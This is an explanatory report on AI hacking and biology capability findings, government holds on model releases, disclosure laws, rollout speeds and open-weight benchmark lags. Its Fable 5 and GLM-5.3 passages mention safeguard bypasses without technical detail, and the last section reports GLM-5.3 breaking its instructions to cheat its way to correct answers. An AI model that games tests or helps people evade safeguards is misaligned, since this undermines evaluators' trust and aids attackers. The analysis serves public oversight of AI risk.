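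At least one important model, Astra, has been through the process. Altman confirmed in an interview with Axios that the administration had reviewed it before release, but he gave no dates (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). To have the full 30 days before Astra's limited release on 3 September, the government would have needed access by 4 August, two days before OpenAI reached its Critical finding. That is possible, because OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI. If access began only after the finding, the government had at most 28 days.

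CAISI's agreements predate the order. By May 2026, it had agreements to test models before release with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the public may no longer see the results. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations and to send them through internal government channels, though this report comes from a small outlet.

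Two plausible reasons for secrecy don't explain why the framework's timetable has to be secret. One is that companies might share less if they expected publication. The other is that a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out could help attackers, but knowing how many days of testing come before a limited release wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

Officials can also help defenders without telling the public about a particular model. The order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the clearinghouse could use a new model during the government's 30 days, software makers might get reports of flaws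 before any partner had access. The order doesn't require this, and its restrictions on how the government may use the models could prevent it.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. That day Altman wrote that, at the government's request, the company was starting with a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", a message quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). General release followed on 9 July:

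9 July − 26 June = 13 days.

This is the best evidence of how much a government intervention delayed a launch, because the company stated its original plan.

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

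OpenAI's own thresholds, which are fixed levels of ability, wouldn't have caused the delay. The company rated the model High in hacking, the same as its predecessors and below Critical. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. The government, however, was comparing the model with a rival's.

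During the 13 days, CAISI tested the model further, while OpenAI continued testing its safeguards and sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Neither has published what the extra testing found, so it is unclear whether the hold led to any important repair.

It is also unclear how much the hold helped defenders. About 20 government-approved organisations had access to the model during the preview, but OpenAI didn't name them or disclose what kind of work they did, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The 13 days were a useful head start if these organisations maintained operating systems and browsers, but did little for security if they were mostly large customers testing the model for office work. OpenAI objected that such holds keep the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others, and called this one a short-term step.

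The hold was an improvement for outsiders. The system card came out with the preview, so security teams had 13 days to read about GPT-5.6 before ordinary customers could use it.

Accounts differ on whether the government required those 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The text of the executive order supports the official's statement, since it rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

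The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that a licence exists in practice. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the government had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid the same treatment. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so OpenAI might have accepted some delay anyway. Still, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, which sounds more like licensing than advice.

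Under both accounts, defenders have little basis for predicting how long the next hold will last, because the 13-day hold came out of a negotiation over one model.

### Fable 5, withdrawn after launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave approved partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

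The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Quartz (2026). It couldn't check customers' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July:

- **On the market before the suspension:** 12 June − 9 June = 3 days
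- **Off the market:** 1 July − 12 June = 19 days

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let it identify some software flaws.

Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could find the same flaws. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several did, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

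Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the most important of these because it is open-weight. Anyone who had downloaded it could produce the results in Amazon's report, regardless of any order to Anthropic. On this evidence, the reported capability remained publicly available throughout the suspension.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic was defending its own product and tested only what Amazon had reported. Weaker models may match Fable 5 on a few simple flaws but still fall far behind on the attacks that its filters are supposed to block. The government may have worried that someone could extend the bypass to those attacks. On 12 June, officials had little time to find out whether this was possible, and a temporary suspension let them avoid relying on a guess.

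Later evidence favours Anthropic. No universal jailbreak for Fable 5 had turned up by 30 June, although expert testers were still looking. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Blocking that technique doesn't show that similar ones will fail.

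For the warning period, the order's timing matters more than its merits, because a suspension after launch can't give defenders more time before launch. Anyone who wanted to attack the safeguards had three days to do so, though the 19 days off the market may have delayed attackers who hadn't yet succeeded.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Approved partners lost access on 12 June, and the government let Anthropic restore it to roughly 100 US companies and agencies 14 days later, on 26 June. Foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so partners could presumably keep searching for flaws with the older Mythos Preview.

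Legal doubts make it harder to predict whether the government will do this again. Export controls normally restrict sending goods or technical information abroad, and can also cover sharing information with a foreigner inside the country. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls them a strained fit for chatbot access because a chatbot's future answers don't yet exist. The Commerce Department might instead have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

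After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials will be able to test the safeguards as well as the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had also agreed to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic's published promise does not specify a number of days or commit the company to telling the public when testing begins.

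### What the disclosure laws require

Three sets of rules cover safety reports from the largest developers. None requires a company to tell the public about a dangerous capability a fixed number of days before release.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force?** | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Voluntary code, published in July 2025; the law behind it has applied since 2 August 2025 |
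| **Before release** | Public safety framework | Public safety framework | Safety framework for the EU's AI Office |
| **At release** | Public report on the model and its risks | Similar public report | Full model report for the AI Office |
| **After release** | Serious incidents to officials within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents to officials within 72 hours | Serious incidents to officials within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
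| **Internal use** | Risk summaries to officials, normally every three months | Similar summaries to officials | No model report for purely internal use |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. Before or when they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside testers. They can withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

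A company that publishes its framework in January gives the public notice of its method. If a particular model then crosses a threshold in June, the company can wait until the deployment report to disclose it.

That report can be due before mass release because of how SB 53 defines deployment. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview for working partners would therefore probably trigger the report before the public can use the model. Outsiders would then get warning equal to the partners' head start, but they get none when a company launches to everyone at once.

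The rules on internal use give only officials earlier notice. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models its own staff use. The state exempts these summaries from its public records law.

Quarterly reporting can still miss a short interval. If a company sent a summary on 30 June, made a finding on 2 July and launched the model on 1 September, the next regular summary would come after the launch. When intervals are as short as those for GPT-5.5 or Astra, quarterly reporting can easily leave officials no better informed than the public. It is better suited to models that stay inside a company for months, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

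Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, close to California's SB 53. It requires a similar report at deployment and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It didn't affect any of the 2026 intervals because it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The European rules give officials more detail. A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promises to send the AI Office a full model report, including why it considers the risks acceptable, by the time it puts a model on the EU market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply an interim report straight away. Officials may therefore receive the full report three weeks after the model is released.

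The public gets less information. Signatories promise to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the Code sets no deadline for publishing it. The Code's benchmark of 20 business days is for outside testers' access to the model, so it may delay the launch without giving anyone else notice.

EU officials can learn that a large model exists before it is finished. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing a training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, or of learning that it will do so. But a regulator can't tell from the number of calculations whether the model can hack into a bank.

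The Act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development, but ties its model report to the market launch.

### Which company pauses delay a release?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The best-known was to the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic had postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. No safety or security incident had prompted the decision, according to the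 passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

This delay applies to a model that doesn't exist yet, so there is no finding to count from. If everything after pretraining takes as long as it would have otherwise, the finding date F and the launch date L both move by the same number of days, d:

(L + d) − (F + d) = L − F.

The measured interval doesn't change, but defenders get six more weeks before Anthropic's next model arrives, during which they can use existing models to repair flaws. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits the benefit, because a rival that doesn't pause could release a similar model first.

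In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic commits to holding back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. If it finds a dangerous capability in a finished model during the pause, each extra day of the pause lengthens the time between the finding and the launch. The public gets a longer warning only if Anthropic announces the finding, and approved defenders get a longer head start only if they have access to the model.

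The pause has no end date, and models already on the market remain available. Leaving the date open is sensible if the filters are the problem, since a company that promised to resume on a fixed date could do so with filters that still didn't work. But outsiders can't plan around an open-ended pause, and Anthropic alone decides when the filters are good enough.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. The company describes this as an experiment. The wait may slow development of the next model, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from releasing the new one during those 14 days. It could still improve safety by giving staff time to notice dangerous behaviour before they use the model to help build its successor.

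According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from staff use to release. The company supports these decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage. The release review can delay a launch directly. The earlier review delays staff use, and it postpones the launch only if the company doesn't make up the time later. OpenAI hasn't set a minimum number of days for either review.

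OpenAI's autumn pause also came early in the process. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Stopping risky tests can prevent an accident but also delay a finding. If OpenAI had kept to a fixed launch date, it would have had 11 fewer days to respond to whatever the tests revealed.

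## Usage figures: how fast a new model reaches hundreds of millions

A model may reach hundreds of millions of people within days of general release, or never. OpenAI offered GPT-5 to every ChatGPT user within two days of launching it in August 2025. In September 2026 it sold Astra only to paying customers, and free users got their first GPT-6 model, which was weaker than Astra, 34 days later.

A headline about a model's "users" can refer to any of four groups:

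- **Account holders** have signed up for the service, though some may no longer visit.
- **People offered the model** can select it, or get it automatically when they open the service.
- **Actual users** have sent it at least one message.
- **People who can reach the dangerous capability** can get the model to do the harmful task, because the company has approved them or because they know a way past the safeguards.

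The last group can be tiny even when the others are huge. A subscriber who uses Astra every day isn't in it, because the public version refuses to build working attacks.

### What the published totals count

Companies rarely publish a number for any of these groups. They usually report how many people used a whole service in the past week or month.

| Service | Date | Users | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
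| ChatGPT | March 2025 | 500 million | A week |
| ChatGPT | August 2025 | About 700 million | A week |
| ChatGPT | 6 August 2026 | 1 billion | A week |
| All OpenAI products | 8 September 2026 | More than 1 billion | A week |
| ChatGPT | October 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | A week |
| Gemini app | October 2026 | More than 1 billion | A month |

The figures for 2025 come from Neowin's *OpenAI* (2025) and Fortune (2025). The next two come from OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) and *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post by its finance chief, Friar (2026). The October figure for ChatGPT comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement. The one for Gemini comes from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

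The usage figures all come from the companies, and the definitions are loose. Neowin attributes the 500 million to ChatGPT alone, while Fortune attributes it to all of OpenAI's products. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users* pointed out that OpenAI didn't specify weekly or monthly users when it first announced a billion "active users". Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive on the Gemini app's billion users without giving any period.

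Someone who opens an app once a month counts towards a monthly total but is left out of most weekly ones. Google's billion would therefore probably be well below ChatGPT's 1.2 billion if both were counted over the same period.

These totals also omit people who use OpenAI's and Google's models through other companies' products. Those companies connect to the models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A patient who types a question into a clinic's chatbot may be using GPT-5 without ever visiting ChatGPT. *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), from the technology site BGR, quotes a launch-day post in which Altman wrote that GPT-5 was already handling more than 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute through the API. Launch-day figures for a single model are rare, but this one measures text and can't be converted into a number of people.

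### GPT-5 reached everyone in two days

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and at one point that day it had reached 20% of paying users. By 9 August, OpenAI had confirmed that all free users and all Plus, Pro and Team subscribers had it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). The rollout was still slower than OpenAI had planned. API traffic roughly doubled in a day, and Altman warned of a capacity shortage the following week.

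ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so the number of people *offered* GPT-5 went from almost none to roughly that many in two days. Google moved nearly as fast that spring, when it began opening Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users within days of release.

The weekly total also gives a rough limit on how long it took people to start using the model. A weekly user opens the service at least once in seven days. If everyone had GPT-5 by day 2 and the usual weekly users returned over the following week, most of them had tried it by day 9. They didn't have to select it, because OpenAI had made it the default and removed many older models.

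The system card came out on launch day, so biosecurity officials had no specific notice before any of this began. The best they had was OpenAI's forecast of 18 June about biology, which named no model or date:

9 August − 18 June = 52 days.

### How many people used the reasoning version

GPT-5 was a family of models. The one OpenAI treated as High in biology was GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version, which works through a problem before it answers. Estimating how many people were using the potentially dangerous model therefore requires knowing how many used that version.

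On 10 August, three days after GPT-5 launched, Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, took this as a sign that few people had used ChatGPT's old menu to switch away from GPT-4o. With GPT-5, OpenAI added an automatic switcher that picks a version for each message, so users could get the reasoning model without knowing it existed.

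Let U be the number of weekly users and P the number of paying subscribers, and assume that all subscribers behave like Plus subscribers. The number using a reasoning model each day after launch is then

0.07 × (U − P) + 0.24 × P = 0.07U + 0.17P.

U was about 700 million. For P, take 20 million as an assumption:

0.07 × 700 million + 0.17 × 20 million = 52 million people a day.

The result depends little on the guess about subscribers, since another 10 million would add only 1.7 million to it. The same method gives at most 8 million a day before the launch, so daily use of reasoning models grew more than sixfold within three days.

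A bigger problem is that Altman may have meant either 7% of all users or 7% of the people who opened ChatGPT that day. If he meant 7% of that day's users, and half of the weekly users visit on a typical day, the estimate falls to 26 million. A reasonable range is therefore 26 to 52 million people a day, or roughly 4% to 7% of the people OpenAI had offered GPT-5.

More people used the reasoning version over a week than on any one day, because different people would have used it on different days. The weekly number could have passed 100 million, but the daily shares aren't enough to tell. Altman also said those shares were still increasing. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) concluded that large numbers of people weren't using AI to its fullest extent. The article was concerned with missed productivity, but its conclusion is reassuring to anyone worried about misuse.

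The 26 to 52 million people used a model that OpenAI rated High, but far fewer could have got it to help with a weapon. Nearly all of them were asking about homework, work and recipes, and the rest would still have run into OpenAI's biology filters.

### When the default model is itself rated High

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, rated High in both cybersecurity and biology, and made it the default for all ChatGPT users (Toback, 2026, *GPT-5.5 Instant*). Users no longer had to select a High-rated model from a menu to use one.

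The 7% adjustment doesn't apply here because the High-rated model was ChatGPT's default, so it should have reached hundreds of millions of people about a week after the rollout finished. By this measure it spread faster than GPT-5 Thinking, although it drew far less attention.

The spread of a rating from a specialist product to the free default took much longer:

- **Cybersecurity:** GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 February to 5 May 2026 = 89 days
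- **Biology:** ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.5 Instant, 17 July 2025 to 5 May 2026 = 292 days

The biology figure overstates the delay, because free users got limited access to GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025, only 23 days after ChatGPT agent came out.

These intervals are more useful to a defender than the two days for GPT-5. A hospital that read the GPT-5.3-Codex card in February had three months before a model with the same rating became the default for everyone. But an Instant model, which answers quickly, may be much worse at a long attack than a coding agent with that rating.

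### Astra's slow route through the price tiers

OpenAI released Astra in stages. It went to the approved organisations first, then to businesses and subscribers to the Pro plans ($100 or $200 a month), according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date in 2026 | Who got what |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Approved organisations get Astra |
| 4 September | Pro and Business customers start to get Astra, and the rollout reaches some Plus subscribers |
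| 22 September | OpenAI releases two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol starts to reach paying users in ordinary chats |
| 8 October | GPT-6 Luna starts to reach free users |
| By 19 November | OpenAI offers a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in Work, Codex and the API |

Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Work, which carries out longer jobs, and in Codex, which writes software. In the ordinary chat window, their best option was still GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. Many subscribers had expected more because OpenAI had announced the model for "all" Plus users. Some Pro subscribers also reported in *Clarification Needed*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, that they couldn't find Astra in their chat window. Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI compensated paying users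 with one extra reset of their usage allowance for each day they waited.

OpenAI left Astra off by default for enterprise customers, according to *ChatGPT Astra Reaches Plus Subscribers for 20 US Dollars a Month*, so employees got it only after an administrator turned it on. Counting everyone on an eligible plan would therefore overstate how many people had the model.

Keeping Astra out of the Plus chat window probably did little for security. Work and Codex let a model continue a task for hours, which a serious hacking attempt requires, while the chat window mostly suits short conversations. The restriction kept Astra away from casual users, who were the least likely to misuse it. OpenAI's other protections, including an extra check that can stop a running task, matter more.

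OpenAI gave two reasons for moving slowly. Astra was its first model with a Critical rating, and it was also very large, so the company had limited computing capacity to run it. If the main obstacle was capacity, free users will get a model like Astra once it is cheap enough to run. If it was safety, they may also have to wait for better safeguards.

### Free users get lighter models, later

In September, OpenAI hadn't said whether free users would ever get Astra. Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus* noted that free users had never received the previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 8 October they got GPT-6 Luna, which Loupia (2026) describes in *GPT‑6 pour tous* as lighter than the subscribers' version.

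The shared GPT-6 name is misleading because Sol and Luna are less capable than Astra, as Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. OpenAI rated the October versions High in cybersecurity and biology, a level below Astra's Critical rating for hacking, and applied the same safeguards as for GPT-5.6, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). A headline announcing "GPT-6 for everyone" was accurate, but it didn't mean that a Critical-rated model had reached a billion people. Thirty-four days after Astra's general release, free users still had no OpenAI model as capable as Astra.

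Free users waited longer for a new default after three of OpenAI's 2026 releases than they did for GPT-5:

| Family | General release | New default for free users | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, by 9 August 2025 | 2 at most |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, week of 6 August 2026 | About 28 |
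| GPT-6 | 4 September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, from 8 October 2026 | 34 |

The wait grew from each of these four families to the next, and in the three from 2026 the free default was a different model from the flagship. The table leaves out the versions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and four cases from one company are weak evidence of a lasting trend. The longer waits may simply reflect a shortage of computing power at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI also tuned the later free models for everyday conversation, which takes extra time whether or not a model is dangerous.

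The other three waits still matter to defenders because the free models have grown more capable. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI treats the August version of Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Free users therefore had a default model treated as High throughout the summer and autumn, while they fell further behind the best model on sale.

### What message limits and prices hold back

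People with access to a model may only be able to use it a little. When GPT-5 launched, free users could send it 10 messages every five hours, or at most about 48 a day, before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. They could also send one message a day to GPT-5 Thinking. With Astra, Pro subscribers could send 50 messages a week in the chat window on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan. Plus subscribers had a limited allowance in Work and Codex and could buy credits for more.

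Such limits hold back large jobs more than small ones. A Plus subscriber would probably run out of allowance long before finishing anything like Astra's 41-hour browser attack, even if the model didn't refuse. A criminal group could buy credits or use the API, so the limits mostly raise the price for professionals.

That price is falling quickly for the weaker models. In September OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, half the price of the previous Sol. Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50. On OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, Luna at its higher settings matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). GPT-5.6 had gone on general release 75 days earlier. Factual accuracy is a different skill from hacking, so the price of a cyberattack may not have fallen as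 far. But a company has much less reason to ration a model it can run for a hundredth of the cost.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna for free users, and a button that makes the model think for longer, subject only to abuse checks. A year earlier, free users had one reasoning message a day.

A $20 paywall won't stop a competent hacker, but it could matter more for biology, where the danger grows with the number of users. If one person in 100 million would seriously try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 12 such people, while 20 million subscribers would probably include none.

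That comparison overstates the protection the paywall gave, because anyone determined enough to attempt a weapon might also be willing to subscribe. The message limits may have protected better. A novice would need help with hundreds of small problems over several months, and one reasoning message a day would have made that very slow.

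## Benchmark comparisons: when rival and open-weight models catch up

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but OpenAI put a model with similar hacking skills on sale 16 days later. By mid-September the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Anthropic considers comparable.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the same tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave both models two kinds of test. Each narrow task requires one skill, such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. The two cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, is the 32-step company network, and the other, Cooling Tower, centres on industrial equipment.

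The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and, for the expert tasks, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level narrow tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Six longest narrow tasks, on a tight budget | Solved all six every time | Solved five of the six every time |
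| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts; newer version, 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None; newer version, 3 of 10 | No reported success |

The two models scored 2.8 points apart on the expert tasks, which The Decoder reports is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's own published score has varied by more than that, since AISI's first report gave it 73%. Both models were well ahead of GPT-5.4, which scored 52.4%.

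Sources also differ on how many times GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones. OpenAI's system card reported one success in ten, Digital Watch reported two, and AISI's later post reported three.

GPT-5.5 had therefore matched the version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested, but had probably only come near the newer one. The scores of six and three out of ten are weak evidence of a gap, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. Cooling Tower is better evidence, because the newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. On the long tasks, which would each take an expert more than eight hours, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth one every time once AISI lifted the limit on how much text it could process.

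Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Fable 5 launched. For the last 47 of those days, anyone could pay for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's filters were the main obstacle for an attacker who wanted a model of that class.

### How to calculate a lag

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. To measure how much longer, researchers compare the release dates of models with similar scores. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out the rule. If an open model comes out on date D with score S, find the earliest date T on which any closed model had scored S or more. Then

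lag = D − T.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 151.60. It came out on 20 April 2026. Among closed models, GPT-5.1 had fallen just short of that score on 13 November 2025, with 149.71, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it five days later, with 153.45:

20 April 2026 − 18 November 2025 = 153 days, or five months.

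The estimated lag is imprecise because Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already passed it in August 2025 and the lag is at least 256 days. If it is at the top, Kimi was better than GPT-5.4 Pro and the lag may disappear. However, this range overstates the uncertainty, because the closed models' intervals also extend further up than down. An error that moves every score together doesn't change the order of the models or the lag.

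The rule also measures backwards from the open model. A defender who has just read about a new closed model wants to know how long an open model will take to reach its score. In June, yaroslavvb found that the best open model scored 51 on another general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open model will reach that score.

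### Five lags for one model

That open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) dated its release to 16 June and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. AISI also tested it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and estimates of its lag range from three months to nearly seven.

| Test | Closed model it resembled | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
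| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 103 |
| AISI, 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 131 |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 131 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 187 |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 204 |

The two government institutes agree on narrow hacking skill, so 131 days is the best-supported figure in the table. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking. A hospital might still care more about the 204-day figure, since someone attacking its network would need to complete many steps in sequence.

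AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026, while results on AISI's narrow tasks put it 5 months behind.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the average lag on Epoch's general index had grown slightly, from 3 months in October 2025 to 4. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

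Some reports in June suggested that GLM-5.2 had already caught up. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding targeted flaws. But finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack, and CAISI's full assessment rated GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

### Did GLM-5.3 reach Mythos Preview's level?

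Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The model led at reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) but trailed at building working attacks (ExploitBench).

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had reached malicious actors. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor and had forecast this development in April, so it has reasons to want its forecast confirmed.

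Epoch's cybersecurity index puts GLM-5.3 a little lower. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

- **GPT-5.4**, March: 157
- **GLM-5.3**, August: 160
- **GPT-5.5**, April: 162
- **Claude Mythos Preview**, April: 165
- **Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra**: 171

Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a two-point gap means little, and a five-point gap might not mean much either.

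Epoch's headline, in Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is a longer lag than the rule above would give. The first closed model to score at least 160 was Mythos Preview, on 7 April, and Z.ai's planned date for the weights was about 28 August:

28 August − 7 April = 143 days, or under five months.

The difference seems to come from the end date. Mantell and Stewart compare GLM-5.3 with the closed models of "6-7 months ago", counting back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for about two months. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

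High scores can also come from cheating. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but also break its instructions to get some answers. Such cheating makes a benchmark score less trustworthy, though it wouldn't deter a criminal from using the model.

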